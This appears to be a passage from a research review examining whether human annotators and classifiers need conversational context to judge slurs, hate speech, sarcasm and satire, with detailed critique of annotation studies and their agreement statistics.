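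*Citizen preferences for online hate speech regulation* (2025) provides the best evidence that people judge mainly by the words. Participants in several countries rated descriptions of social media posts that varied in both content and context. Some features of the content had a large effect on how hateful the posts seemed, while the context had little effect. These are averages, however, and they can hide large effects on a few posts, which are the ones that concern critics of content-only classifiers. If context moved the rating of one post in 50 by 50 points on a 100-point scale and did not affect the rest, the average effect would be only one point.

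### Banning words and banning abuse

Most of these experiments measured how offensive people found a remark, not whether the speaker was abusing anyone. *Subjective Isms?* (Cercas Curry, Abercrombie and Talat, 2024) argues that researchers who study abusive language often confuse hate with offence. Offence is an individual reaction. An American is more likely than a European to be offended when someone burns the American flag, and neither is mistaken. Sexism and racism rely on stereotypes that people in a culture share, so a statement can be sexist even if nobody who reads it minds. One of the paper's examples is "women need to be protected", which some annotators may not recognize as harmful because it sounds kind.

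Cercas Curry and colleagues recommend that annotators label hate and offence separately. They also want researchers to recruit annotators with experience of the prejudice in question, citing earlier work in which White annotators were much worse than Black annotators at identifying anti-Black racism. Separate labels could help researchers interpret disagreements over reclaimed slurs. Two annotators who disagree about whether a post is offensive may both be reporting their reactions accurately, but if they disagree about whether the writer is expressing hatred, at least one has probably misjudged the post.

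The distinction doesn't mean that a program can recognize hate from the text alone. Cercas Curry and colleagues say that what counts as hate depends on the culture and the period, and that its borders are fuzzy. They also propose that a text be classed as hate speech if it contains a stereotype. Taken literally, this test would include a post that quotes a stereotype to refute it.

Allan (2016), in *Contextual determinants on the meaning of the N word*, similarly says that people who want to eradicate the n-slur confuse the word's form with its frequent use as a slur. In the film *Pulp Fiction*, Allan finds at least one derogatory use and three in which Black characters express camaraderie. These uses need different labels if the task is to detect whether a speaker is abusing someone, but they could all count as offensive if the task is to detect whether the word might hurt somebody in the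 audience.

How well a text-only rule works depends on what a website wants to ban. Suppose 100 posts contain a slur. Of these, 55 abuse someone and distress readers, another 15 abuse nobody but still distress readers, and the remaining 30 do neither. A program that flags all 100 makes no mistakes if the website bans the word itself, 30 mistakes if it bans posts that distress readers, and 45 if it bans only abuse.

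A website could ban a word because of its usual effect on readers, without judging what each writer meant. It would still have to decide whether the ban covers homonyms, such as the word for a gearbox that is spelled like the t-slur. *Beyond the Conversation* (Moreno and Pérez-Navarro, 2021) offers another reason for caution, that even non-derogatory uses of slurs can be harmful. *The harms of non-derogatory uses of slurs and the Potential Normalization Argument* (Zeman, 2025) examines one version of this worry, that friendly uses make a slur seem normal and so encourage hostile ones. That argument depends on what happens after people have seen a word many times, which ratings of single sentences can't show.

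A ban on a slur also removes posts by members of the targeted group who have reclaimed the word or are describing how someone abused them. A website may accept these removals to keep the word away from other readers. But a classifier that labels those posts as abuse is wrong, even if the ban covers them.

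## What annotators got wrong in a corpus of Reddit slurs

Kurrek and colleagues turned Hom's distinctions between kinds of slur use into labels and had people apply them to 40,000 Reddit comments. They described this corpus in a 2020 paper. Two years later, they cited only that paper for the claim that people struggle with satire and homonyms when they lack context. The paper contains some evidence about satire, all from one forum, and hardly any about homonyms.

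### Building the corpus

The researchers started with 2.6 million comments from 2007 to 2019 that contained the f-slur, the n-slur or the t-slur. They picked forums that were supportive of the targeted groups, hostile to them or neither, because a random sample would have included few of the rarer uses, such as reclaimed ones. A random sample would, however, have shown how common each use was. For the t-slur, the supportive forums included asktransgender, the hostile ones included GenderCritical, and one of the others was about cars.

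They also dropped the longest and shortest quarters of the comments. This probably made the annotators' job easier, since short comments contain the fewest clues to their meaning. Because of these choices, the corpus can't show how often people misread slurs on Reddit as a whole.

The corpus has four labels, with twelve subcategories if homonyms count as one. *Derogatory* comments express contempt for a person or group. This label includes slurs that stand alone, slurs that sexualize someone, and self-deprecation, as when a commenter agreed that they looked like "a [f-slur]". *Appropriative* comments reclaim the word. The third label, *non-derogatory* for short, covers comments by people who object to a slur, quote it, discuss it, recall being called it, or use it sarcastically. The fourth label is for *homonyms*.

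The corpus has no separate label for satire. If a trans person parodies a transphobe, the comment could count as sarcasm or as reclamation, and an annotator who takes it literally will label it derogatory.

The researchers chose 20 annotators of varied sexuality, ethnicity and gender from 412 applicants. Their two days of training included labelling two batches of 200 comments and discussing their answers. An algorithm then paired annotators who were as demographically different as possible. Each pair labelled 1,000 comments per round, and everyone changed partners between the four rounds.

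If both partners chose the same label, it went into the corpus without further review. If they disagreed, the researchers decided. The researchers' ethics approval didn't allow them to compare annotators' labels with their demographics, so the study can't show whether trans annotators understood the t-slur comments better than others.

### Where the annotators disagreed

After the researchers removed 189 unusable comments, 39,811 remained. The partners had agreed on 31,034 of them, or 78%. Kappa was 0.60, at the low end of the usual range for this kind of work. It was highest for the t-slur (0.65) and lowest for the n-slur (0.51).

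| Final label | Comments | Share in dispute | Comments in dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Derogatory | 20,531 | 9% | 1,855 |
| Non-derogatory | 16,729 | 35% | 5,915 |
| Homonym | 1,998 | 32% | 631 |
| Appropriative | 553 | 68% | 376 |

The 9% is low partly because the table sorts comments by their final label, which the researchers chose for disputed comments. They labeled more than three times as many of these non-derogatory as derogatory. The figures may therefore exaggerate how much easier annotators found it to recognize abuse than to judge other comments.

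The three researchers who wrote the paper also decided 376 of the 553 appropriative labels, so using this corpus to test whether a classifier recognizes reclaimed slurs mostly measures how well the classifier agrees with them.

Some of the disagreements didn't affect whether a comment counted as abusive. If one annotator thinks a comment reclaims a slur and the other thinks it discusses the slur, both consider it harmless.

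Kurrek and colleagues identified three probable causes of disagreement: overlapping labels, satire and a lack of context. Because the labels overlapped, annotators sometimes mislabelled comments that discussed abuse or reclamation as examples of it. More context wouldn't necessarily have helped, because the difficulty was choosing between the labels.

### The check on the parody forum

Satire was mainly a problem in one forum, transgendercirclejerk, which describes itself as a parody for trans people. The researchers had listed it among the supportive forums, but the annotators labelled many of its comments derogatory.

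One of these comments called for "[t-slur] control" instead of gun control and ended with a scrambled version of the slogan that if you outlaw guns, only outlaws will have guns. The result makes no sense, so a careful reader might have recognized the parody from the text alone. Anyone who took the comment literally probably misread it. Another comment said "I'm stuck in [t-slur] reality", in capital letters. Its writer was transgender, but nothing in the text shows that, so the error here looks like one of missing context.

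The researchers relabelled 100 comments from this forum that the corpus listed as derogatory, this time with access to the full thread and the writer's history. Their labels differed from the annotators' for 44 of the comments.

In most of these cases, both annotators probably made the same mistake. Across the corpus, paired annotators agreed on 91% of the comments with a derogatory label. If they agreed at the same rate on these 100, they disagreed on at most 9 of the 44, and both chose "derogatory" for at least 35.

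The result doesn't show how many labels changed because of the added context. The researchers chose a forum where the labels already looked wrong. In a forum whose members despise trans people, the threads would presumably have confirmed most of the derogatory labels. The check also included no comments that annotators had labelled harmless, so it couldn't find mistakes among those labels. The people who relabelled the comments had designed the labels, and they knew that the forum was a parody and that all 100 comments had the same label.

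The check also had no control group to relabel the same comments without the extra information. Some labels would have changed anyway, since two people who read the same text often disagree. As a rough guide to how often, when one annotator in the corpus called a comment derogatory, the partner chose something else at most 19% of the time (8,777 out of 46,129 labels). That total counts two labels for each of the 18,676 comments that both partners called derogatory, plus at most 8,777 "derogatory" labels from annotators whose partner disagreed.

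At that rate, a fresh reader without any context might have changed up to 19 of the 100 labels, leaving at least 25 changes to explain. This estimate is rough. Parody is harder to read than most comments, which would raise the number, but two people had probably already agreed on most of these labels, which would lower it.

It is also unclear how many of the 44 comments were satire. In 2020 the researchers presented the result as evidence that *appropriative* language is hard to label without context, and they left satire for future work, but their 2022 paper mentions satire and homonyms. The parody forum gives some support to the claim about satire, because its members imitate people who hate them and annotators often took the imitations as sincere. But a single forum can't show how often people misjudge satire elsewhere.

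### Homonyms

The evidence on homonyms is weaker still. Annotators disagreed about 32% of the comments finally labelled as homonyms, slightly less than for non-derogatory comments in general. The researchers didn't relabel any homonyms with context, so there is no figure comparable to the 44 changes.

Almost 96% of the homonyms involve the t-slur. Most of the others involve the f-slur, which can also mean a bundle or a British meatball, and only about three involve the n-slur. The 32% therefore mostly reflects one word, which drivers and skateboarders use in their own ways. An annotator who had never heard the skateboarding term could easily have mislabeled it, but a glossary might have helped as much as the rest of the thread.

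Kurrek and colleagues give an example of a difficult homonym in which a trans skateboarder writes about asking friends whether they knew why it was "so ironic" to love skating "[t-slur]". The pun is clear without further context because the writer mentions both being trans and skating. The comment is difficult to label because it uses the skateboarding term while also alluding to the slur, and annotators could choose only one label.

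*MultiPRIDE at EVALITA 2026* (Ferrando, Draetta and colleagues, 2026) describes a later dataset that contains a similar case. For each of 4,983 social media posts in Italian, Spanish and English, five annotators judged whether the LGBTQ-related terms were reclaimed, and the majority decided the label. The writer of one English post says they use the t-slur all the time, but only when working on their cars, and adds that trans people and drag queens are "too fabulous" for abbreviations. The post was labelled "reclaimed", although the writer meant a car part. The meaning is clear from the post, but the annotators could answer only yes or no, and neither answer describes a homonym well.

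Other homonyms in the Reddit corpus are easy to recognize. One comment mentions "transmissions" in the same sentence, and another describes a skateboarder doing a kickflip. In 2022, Kurrek and colleagues trained a text-only BERT classifier on the corpus, and it mislabelled only 6.3% of the homonyms as derogatory. Some homonyms do need context, and the Honda comment may be one, but the 2020 paper provides no evidence that this is common.

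### Annotators from the targeted groups

*IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (Chance, Pattichis and colleagues, 2026) found that members of a community often disagree with one another, which suggests that unfamiliarity with the community is not the main reason annotators go wrong.

The researchers recruited LGBTQ people, Black people and women through networks for AI researchers. Each person chose to annotate posts containing the f-slur, the n-slur or the "b-word", an insult for women. Each word had 100 posts, and the annotators saw only the text. The researchers gave them no training because they wanted to avoid biasing them and believed that people from these networks already understood why careful annotation matters. The instructions asked the annotators to answer from their own experience.

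Twenty-one people finished the task. The paper's passage on recruitment lists nine annotators for the f-slur and six for the b-word, but elsewhere the numbers are reversed. The reversed numbers are almost certainly correct, since the tables show 600 responses per question for the f-slur and 900 for the b-word. Both versions list six annotators for the n-slur.

The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is similar to kappa but allows for more than two annotators and for missing answers. Averaged over seven questions, alpha was 0.15 for the f-slur, 0.06 for the n-slur and 0.21 for the b-word. These averages make agreement look somewhat worse than it was, because most people skipped one optional question, and another asked them to distinguish two kinds of reclamation, which they found difficult. For the question of whether the slur was derogatory, alpha was 0.27 for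 the f-slur, 0.19 for the n-slur and 0.33 for the b-word. These figures are still far below the 0.60 in the Reddit corpus, although those annotators had trained together and were labelling different material.

Two of the questions concerned the author's identity. Annotators had to suppose that the author belonged to the targeted group and say whether they would want a moderation program to report the post as hate speech. Then they answered again, supposing that the author was an outsider. This made a large difference to their answers:

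| Word | Would report if the author is a member | Would report if the author is an outsider | Alpha, member | Alpha, outsider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| f-slur | 29% | 56% | 0.17 | 0.24 |
| n-slur | 24% | 54% | 0.17 | −0.06 |
| b-word | 41% | 56% | 0.20 | 0.25 |

Annotators still often disagreed. Average alpha was 0.18 when they supposed the author was a group member and 0.15 when they supposed the author was an outsider, and the n-slur alone accounts for that small difference. For the other two words, they agreed slightly more when they supposed the author was an outsider.

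The study didn't include a version of this question that left the author's identity unspecified, so it can't show whether knowing the author improves agreement. But it does show that people given the same information about an author can change many of their answers because of it and still disagree about which posts to report.

### Missing context or different values

One explanation is that the annotators still had too little context. They knew whether to treat the author as a member of the group, but not who the author was talking to or what had happened before. Two annotators gave opposite labels to a post that said certain women "want a lemonade moment so bad". One thought it was about Beyoncé, who released an album called *Lemonade*, and the other thought it was nonsense. An interviewee said some posts about women came with so little context that they "could be nothing or hate speech".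 Seeing the conversation might well have helped annotators agree in these cases.

Another explanation is that people understand a post in the same way but judge it differently. One trans interviewee did not reclaim the f-slur, because they thought mainly cisgender gay men had done so. Another said that people in some places outside the United States used the b-word more explicitly to keep women in their place. An interviewee discussing the f-slur said that "different people are just going to have a different emotional response". Seeing the thread wouldn't remove these differences. A website that wanted a single rule would have to decide whose view to follow.

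Chance and colleagues favour this second explanation, and conclude that disagreement is an essential part of how communities see reclaimed slurs. Their interviews make this plausible, but they spoke to only seven people, and missing context could explain the agreement scores equally well. The researchers acknowledge that their sample was small and unusual, since the recruits came from AI networks. A different sample might have disagreed less, though this doesn't weaken the finding that members of a group can disagree.

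Unclear instructions can also cause disagreement. In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021), raters sometimes lacked the context to judge a text's toxicity. They also didn't know whether satire should count as toxic, or whether quoting a toxic remark to disagree with it should. A rater could therefore recognize satire and still not know how to label it.

Clear rules may explain why another group of annotators appeared to agree more often. In *Harmful Speech Detection by Language Models Exhibits Gender-Queer Dialect Bias*, Dorn, Morstatter and colleagues (2024) inserted different slurs into 109 tweets by non-binary people. Six trans and non-binary annotators judged whether the resulting tweets were harmful, with two assigned to each tweet. They agreed on 83% assuming the author belonged to the targeted group and on 69.5% assuming the author was an outsider.

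Unlike the annotators in the 2026 study, these annotators had a written definition of harm. Most of the harms it listed counted only if an outsider wrote the post, so the definition settled many cases in advance. The percentages also make agreement look better than it was. Only about 15% of the posts by supposed members counted as harmful, and two people who each labeled a random 15% of posts as harmful would agree about 74% of the time. (This is approximate, because annotators could also answer "uncertain".) The researchers also discarded 88 cases in which one annotator answered "harmful" and the other "not harmful".

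Comparing datasets doesn't settle how much context helps. In the multilingual dataset, annotators saw users' profile descriptions, which can reveal whether somebody is gay or trans, with the Italian and Spanish posts but not the English ones. Agreement between annotators (alpha) was 0.60 for Italian, 0.30 for Spanish and 0.16 for English. This pattern would be expected if profiles helped, but the languages also differ in other ways. Ferrando and colleagues note that some words in the Italian posts were almost always reclaimed and others almost never, so annotators could often go by the word itself.

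Annotators also disagree when they can see the conversation. In *ToxiREX* (Schouten, Markov and Vossen, 2026), native speakers of six languages labelled nearly 3,000 Reddit comments, each highlighted in a thread that showed the original post and a chain of replies. They still gave different answers, and the researchers found that many of these were defensible interpretations of the same comment. The annotators had to describe in detail what each comment implied, which gave them more opportunities to differ than a yes-or-no question would have. Nobody labelled the comments without the thread, so the study can't show how much more annotators would have disagreed without it.

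## Experiments that label the same posts with and without context

Since 2020, several teams have tested how often context changes people's judgements by collecting two sets of labels for the same posts, one from annotators who saw only the text and one from annotators who also saw some of the conversation. Between about 5% and 38% of the labels differed, depending on the experiment. Context made posts look more abusive in some experiments and less abusive in others.

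### Random comments from Wikipedia and news sites

Pavlopoulos and colleagues drew 250 random comments from Wikipedia's talk pages, where editors discuss articles. One group of paid online workers saw only the comments. A separate group also saw the discussion's title and the parent comment, which is the one being answered. Three people in each group judged each comment.

The two groups reached different verdicts on 13 comments, or 5.2%. Nine were judged toxic only with the parent comment and four only without it. One of the four read "interpreted in what manner? Flaming gays? Or Burn a gay?", which sounds menacing by itself. In the parent comment, another editor had said that people might interpret the flame on a gay pride emblem in an unexpected way, and the writer was asking how.

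With only thirteen changed labels, a split at least as uneven as nine to four would happen about 27% of the time if context had no effect and each change were equally likely to go either way. The researchers also collected labels for another 20,000 random talk page comments, half shown with the parent comment and half without. Annotators called 1.5% of the comments toxic with the parent and 0.6% without it, which is better evidence that context makes Wikipedia comments look worse. But the two halves contained different comments, so they can't show how many labels would have changed.

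Both percentages are far below those from the small experiment, in which annotators called 6.4% of comments toxic with the parent and 4.4% without it. This may be because the comments in the larger sample were longer on average, or because most of the workers were probably different, as the small experiment relied on closed groups of 19 and 23 people. The share of toxic labels differed much more between the two experiments than between comments shown with and without the parent.

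In *Toxicity Detection can be Sensitive to the Conversational Context*, Xenos, Pavlopoulos and colleagues (2021) ran a larger experiment with 10,000 random comments from Civil Comments, an archive of discussions on news websites. The archive already had labels from people who saw each comment alone. The researchers recruited five new annotators per comment and showed them the parent comment too. When they converted the answers to yes-or-no labels, 5.3% of the labels changed, almost the same share as on Wikipedia.

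This time, however, context mostly made comments look milder. The share of annotators who found a comment toxic fell for 24% of the comments and rose for 10%. Later papers have confused the two results. Xenos and colleagues described their result as consistent with the Wikipedia experiment. *Quantifying the impact of context on the quality of manual hate speech annotation* (Ljubešić, Mozetič and Kralj Novak, 2022) cited both as evidence that context makes comments look more hateful.

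*"You" Is Not Toxic* (Yue and Vance, 2026) reanalysed 9,903 of the news comments and found that the original annotators had called 7.2% toxic, while annotators who saw the parent comment called only 1.2% toxic. Yue and Vance must have used a slightly different cut-off from Xenos and colleagues, since a net fall of six points requires at least 6% of the labels to change. The parent comment alone is unlikely to have caused such a large fall. The two groups of annotators worked on separate projects, and the new annotators may have been more lenient. Nobody asked the new annotators to judge the same comments without the parent, which would have settled the question.

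The change in toxicity score for a third of the comments is also less impressive than it sounds. Xenos and colleagues say that ten people originally judged each comment, but Yue and Vance found that most comments in the archive had only four judges. Four people can produce a score of 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%, while five can produce 0%, 20%, 40% and so on. The two scores can match only if both groups are unanimous, so a single dissenting vote counts as a change.

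### Swearing in Twitter threads

Menini and colleagues kept more of the procedure constant. They took 8,018 tweets that each had at least one earlier tweet in the thread and hired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. The workers first judged each tweet after reading all the earlier tweets in its thread. About three months later, workers from the same pool judged the tweets alone. In each round, three workers judged each tweet, and the majority judgment became its label.

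The workers called 1,472 tweets (18%) abusive when they saw them alone and 800 (10%) when they saw the thread. At least 672 labels changed, or 8.4% of the total. The number is higher if context also made some tweets look abusive that had seemed harmless alone.

Many of the changes involved swearing. When annotators saw tweets without their threads, they labeled them much as a program that looks for swear words would. The researchers measured how closely profanity and abusive labels went together using the phi coefficient, which runs from 0 for no association to 1 for a perfect one. It was 0.77 for tweets seen alone and 0.39 for tweets seen in their threads.

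In one thread, a user plans to phone someone and ask whether nobody answered their email because the other person is "fucking handling it, or fucking ignoring it". They ask their followers to wish them luck. A second user replies: "'I'm fucking hanging up now.' *click*". Someone who sees only the reply may think that an angry person is ending a call. Someone who reads the whole thread can see that the second user is jokingly playing the person who will answer the phone, swear back and hang up.

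The thread makes the joke much clearer, but the text also contains clues. The quotation marks and the "click" suggest that the writer is acting out a scene. Even a reader who misses this can see that the swear word emphasizes "hanging up" and doesn't insult anybody. If an annotator called the reply abusive, misreading was probably at least part of the reason.

In a second thread, one user wrote that they would try to stop calling women the b-word, and another replied "hell yeah" and then used the b-word about women. Menini and colleagues read the exchange as a joke between friends. Someone who thinks the word demeans women might understand the joke and still call the reply abusive.

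Because the workers judged the tweets in context first, some might have remembered a conversation when they saw the tweet again, though after three months most probably would not. Remembering it would have made them more likely to call the isolated tweet harmless, so the experiment would have understated the effect of context. If the workers became more or less strict between rounds, that could have biased the result in either direction. The instructions for the first round also told workers to consider the earlier tweets, so they may have paid more attention to the thread than a busy moderator would.

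Menini and colleagues report that longer threads made tweets look more harmless. Workers who could see the thread called 12% of tweets abusive when there was one earlier tweet and 6% when there were more than five. But workers who saw the tweets alone also called fewer of those from long threads abusive, 14% against 20% for those from the shortest threads. Seeing the thread reduced the number of abusive labels by 56% in the long threads and by 42% in the shortest ones. The additional context may well have contributed to the lower rate in long threads, but part of the difference comes from the tweets themselves.

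### Answers to hateful comments

The highest figure comes from Yu, Blanco and Hong (2022), in *Hate Speech and Counter Speech Detection*. They searched Reddit for comments containing words from two lists of hateful terms, then paired these comments with their parents and with their replies, which gave 6,846 pairs. Annotators labelled the reply in each pair as hate, neutral or "counter-hate", meaning that it challenged hate in another comment. To make sure annotators read the parent, the researchers showed it first and delayed the reply by a few seconds. Other annotators labelled the replies without seeing the parents.

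The labels differed for 38.3% of the comments. (The paper's abstract wrongly says that judgements change for "most comments".) Counter-hate changed most. Of the comments that annotators called counter-hate when they saw the parent, annotators who didn't see it called only 26% counter-hate, 55% neutral and 19% hateful. It is hard to tell whether someone is challenging a comment without seeing the comment.

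The other experiments asked only whether a post was abusive, so a fairer comparison counts only changes between "hate" and the other two labels. The published percentages imply that about 21% of the comments changed this way. About 12% were labeled hateful only with the parent and 9% only without it. The remaining changes were between neutral and counter-hate, and a moderator looking for hate speech would leave both alone.

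Some of these comments show clearly what is lost without context. "A brick is more effective" looks like advice about building, and annotators who saw it alone called it neutral, but it was a reply to a comment saying that a woman needed "a high-five in the face with a chair".

In other cases, the parent comment seems to have changed annotators' opinion of the writer more than their understanding of the words. "Maybe you're an a**hole if they treat you like that?" is an insult with or without its parent. Annotators labeled it hateful when they saw it alone, but counter-hate once they saw that the other person had just described women as extremely stupid. Xenos and colleagues give a similar example, in which someone asks "Do all Chinese look alike to you?" and accuses another reader of bigotry. Of the annotators who saw only this comment, 70% found it toxic. None of those who saw the parent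 did, because its writer had complained that "they" had ruined their own country's environment and were now coming here to do the same.

Readers can tell from the text that the writer is accusing someone of racism, and from the parent post whether the accusation is fair. On a website that forbids all insults, the parent post would not change the label.

### Who reads a post and who wrote it

People can also react differently to the same context. In *A study towards contextual understanding of toxicity in online conversations*, Madhyastha, Founta and Specia (2023) took 1,500 Reddit comments that moderators had removed. Some annotators saw only the comment, while others also saw the title and image of the post it responded to. The researchers split the comments randomly into three batches of 500 and used one to compare women with men, one to compare annotators on the political left, centre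 and right, and one to compare age groups. Within each group, different annotators did the two versions of the task, and three people judged each comment.

| Annotators | Toxic, comment alone | Toxic, with title and image |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 50.6% | 55.7% |
| Men | 47.4% | 51.4% |
| Left | 27.4% | 34.8% |
| Centre | 23.4% | 31.0% |
| Right | 10.2% | 4.8% |
| Under 30 | 22.2% | 31.0% |
| 30 and over | 29.6% | 34.2% |

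Context raised the share of toxic labels in every group except right-leaning annotators, for whom the share fell by half. If the title and image had only clarified what each comment meant, the share should have moved in the same direction in every group. The annotators probably disagreed about what was acceptable. However, different annotators labelled the comments with and without context, so an unusually lenient set of right-leaning annotators in the context condition could also explain the fall.

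The apparent increases may come from offensive titles and images, because annotators who saw these had to judge whether the "whole sample" was toxic, including the post. Across the experiment, they gave a toxic verdict 37.9% of the time, compared with 33.5% for annotators who saw only the comment. But they considered the comment itself toxic in only 81% of their toxic verdicts, or about 31% of all their judgements, which is slightly less than without context.

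In 2019, Maarten Sap and colleagues asked people to judge tweets in African American English and told some of them the tweet's likely dialect or the writer's likely race. Those given this information were significantly less likely to call the tweets offensive. Classifiers trained on labels from annotators who lacked it were up to twice as likely to call tweets in this dialect offensive as other tweets.

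The dialect was already visible in the text, so annotators who knew it well would have learned little from being told. The information may have corrected other annotators' misunderstandings, since an expression that sounds rude in one dialect can be ordinary in another. It may also have made annotators worry about seeming prejudiced. The lower ratings don't show which of these happened, or whether the annotators became more accurate.

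### Why the figures differ

| Experiment | Posts | Context shown | Labels changed | Effect of context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pavlopoulos and colleagues | 250 random Wikipedia comments | Parent and title | 5.2% | More toxic |
| Xenos and colleagues | 10,000 random news comments | Parent | 5.3% | Less toxic |
| Menini and colleagues | 8,018 tweets from threads | All earlier tweets | At least 8.4% | Less abusive |
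| Yu and colleagues | 6,846 Reddit comments found through hateful words | Parent | 38.3% (about 21% for hate or not) | Slightly more hateful |
| Madhyastha and colleagues | 1,500 removed Reddit comments | Title and image of the post | At least 3% | More toxic for most groups |

Sampling probably explains much of the gap between 5% and 21%. Most randomly sampled comments are plainly harmless, and reading the parent comment would not change that. Searching for hateful words turns up heated arguments, in which it is often unclear who is attacking whom.

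The platform may affect whether context makes a post look more or less abusive. Friends swear at each other on Twitter, so seeing the thread often makes a tweet look friendlier. Wikipedia editors are more likely to be strangers who have to stay civil, and a polite remark such as "Great argument!" may turn out to be sarcastic in context.

Showing more context doesn't guarantee that annotators will use it. When Pavlopoulos and colleagues tried including more of the earlier comments, annotators tended to ignore them all, so the researchers showed only the parent comment and asked whether it was more or less toxic than the reply. Yu and colleagues used their delay for the same purpose, to get annotators to read the context. If annotators skip the context, an experiment will underestimate its effect.

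Annotators also disagree when nothing about the task has changed, and this can look like an effect of context. Suppose that context makes no difference and that annotators always agree on 85% of posts. For each of the other 15%, an annotator has a 30% chance of answering "toxic". A majority of three will then call such a post toxic with probability 3 × 0.3² × 0.7 + 0.3³ = 0.216, and two separate groups of three will reach different verdicts with probability 2 × 0.216 × 0.784 = 0.34. The verdicts would therefore differ on 0.15 × 0.34, or about 5%, of all posts, the same share that changed in the two random samples.

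For both the tweets and the news comments, most of the labels that changed did so in one direction. Random disagreement can't explain that, but a difference in strictness between two groups of annotators can, and the experiments contain signs of large differences. The people who built the dataset had already labeled the 8,018 tweets that Menini and colleagues used, and had marked 1,931 of them as abusive. The new workers marked 1,472 as abusive when they judged the tweets alone. That difference of 459 is about two thirds of the 672-tweet difference between the rounds with and without context, though some of it probably arose because the first team had defined abuse differently.

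The Reddit experiment shows the same problem. Without context, the male and female annotators called about half of their batch toxic, while the two age groups called about a quarter of theirs toxic. The researchers had divided the comments at random, so this difference must come mostly from the annotators or the procedure. It is several times larger than most of the changes they attributed to context.

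The best remedy is a control group that labels the same posts again under the same conditions. None of the experiments in the table reports how many labels would have changed in such a group. As a partial substitute, Yue and Vance compare one annotator with the majority of the others who saw the same news comment without its parent. Among comments that the majority considered harmless, the single annotator flagged 6% of those without "you" or a related word and 10% of those with at least four such words. One person is less reliable than a majority, so these figures exaggerate the noise in majority labels.

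Ljubešić and colleagues designed an experiment that can separate noise from the effect of context. Ten trained annotators labelled 10,759 YouTube comments from discussions of videos about COVID-19. They first read whole threads in order, and two weeks later they saw individual comments in shuffled order, without the threads. Two people labelled each comment in each round, and nobody saw the same comment twice.

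With such data, one can count how often two annotators disagree when both saw the thread, when neither did, and when only one did. Let *p* be the probability that an annotator calls a comment hateful with the thread, and *q* the probability without it. Two people who saw the thread disagree with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), and two who didn't disagree with probability 2*q*(1 − *q*). A mixed pair disagrees with probability *p*(1 − *q*) + *q*(1 − *p*). Subtracting the average of the first two from the third leaves (*p* − *q*)², which is zero if context has no effect on how the comment is labeled. An average of 0.08 over all comments could mean that context reverses every annotator's label on 8% of them, or that it changes the probability of a hateful label by 0.5 on 32% of them.

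The researchers used the design mainly to test whether context improves agreement among annotators. Eight of the ten annotators agreed more with the others when they could see the thread, a difference unlikely to arise by chance (p = 0.014). Agreement improved more for replies than for comments that started a discussion, as expected if replies depend more on what came before. Without the thread, annotators more often chose "acceptable", especially for comments that incited violence.

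The YouTube result contradicts the Reddit experiment by Madhyastha and colleagues, in which context reduced agreement in all three batches. Kappa fell from 0.36 to 0.20 in the batch that compared men and women. The YouTube annotators were students who had each labelled about 20,000 English comments before, and they judged only the comment. The Reddit annotators were online workers who also judged a title and an image, which gave them more to disagree about.

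Vidgen and colleagues' Contextual Abuse Dataset contains about 27,000 Reddit posts and comments. Its annotators saw whole conversations but, as in *ToxiREX*, they often disagreed, and Yu and colleagues report a kappa of only 0.267. This dataset, too, has no matching set of labels made without context.

*ModelCitizens* (2025) used a more artificial method. A language model wrote one harmful and one benign conversation around each of 2,520 computer-generated posts, and people inside and outside the targeted groups then labeled them. This can show how far context could change a post's label, but not how often it does so in real discussions.

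Language models are no substitute for human annotators in these experiments, because context can affect their labels in the opposite direction. Yue and Vance compared the two on news comments. People who saw the parent comment were 3.4 times as likely to call a reply toxic when the parent was toxic as when it wasn't, compared with 2.5 times for people who didn't see it. Showing the parent to the model Claude Haiku 5.5 lowered its ratio from 1.5 to 1.2.

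### How common context-dependent posts are

Xenos and colleagues conclude that posts whose toxicity depends on the conversation are rare. Such posts made up about 5% of both random samples, and noise may account for much of that. Complete reversals are rarer still. The researchers used a program to find the 250 news comments most likely to depend on their parent comments. These depended on context more often than a random 250, but the share of annotators who found the comment toxic moved by 70 points or more in very few of them. The researchers also suggest that if the parent comment seldom matters, subtler kinds of context may matter even less often.

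One reply is that datasets built without context leave these posts out. A search for hateful words would never find "A brick is more effective". Yu and colleagues have this post only because they also collected replies to comments containing such words. Pavlopoulos and colleagues acknowledge that even their random sample may understate the effect of context in conversations that are sarcastic or about communities that often face abuse.

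This is a good criticism of datasets built from keyword searches, but it doesn't explain the 5%, which comes from random samples. A random sample contains context-dependent posts in their true proportion, but the 5% is misleading because so few of the posts are abusive. At least one of the two groups of annotators called 20 of the 250 Wikipedia comments toxic, and they agreed on only 7. The group that saw the parent comments found 16 toxic, 9 of which had seemed harmless to the group that saw them alone.

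The other experiments show the same pattern. At least 46% of the tweets that workers called abusive when they saw them alone lost that label in context. Going by Yue and Vance's figures, at least five out of six toxic labels on the news comments also disappeared. So context can change a small share of all labels but a large share of the abusive ones, which determine what a website removes. These shares probably overstate the effect of context, because noise is also concentrated in borderline posts, but without a control group nobody can say by how much.

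In another respect, the experiments may underestimate how much context matters, because most showed annotators only the parent comment or the earlier messages in the thread. For the Honda comment, for instance, the name of the forum might reveal much more than the parent. The 5% doesn't include posts that people misjudge because they don't know the community, the writer or the news.

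## How well readers recognise satire and sarcasm in text

Satire is the hardest case for a content-only classifier because satirists imitate the people they mock. Someone mocking a racist expresses the racist's opinions, often in the racist's vocabulary, and the better the imitation, the harder it is to distinguish from real racism by the text alone. Readers may recognise the joke only because they know who wrote it, where it appeared or what it was about. Annotators who saw only the text missed satire in posts from the trans parody forum in the Reddit slur corpus.

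Most experiments have studied sarcasm, or the broader category of *verbal irony*, in which a speaker says something while conveying a mocking or critical attitude towards it. These experiments are relevant to satire, which usually relies on irony, but few of the posts in them are satire and even fewer look abusive.

### Echo and pretence

Linguists have two main theories of how irony works. According to the echo theory, an ironic speaker repeats a thought they attribute to someone else while showing that they reject it. According to the pretence theory, the speaker pretends to be someone who would say such a thing and expects the audience to recognise the pretence. Wilson (2006), in *The pragmatics of verbal irony*, notes that some scholars consider the two theories impossible to tell apart.

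Suppose a female mathematics professor posts "Women just can't do maths" below the news that a woman has won a major mathematics prize. On the echo theory, she is repeating an opinion she has heard from others to show how ridiculous it is. On the pretence theory, she is playing a man who says this to people who agree with him, and her followers are supposed to enjoy the performance. On both theories, the post is satire because of her attitude, which none of its words express.

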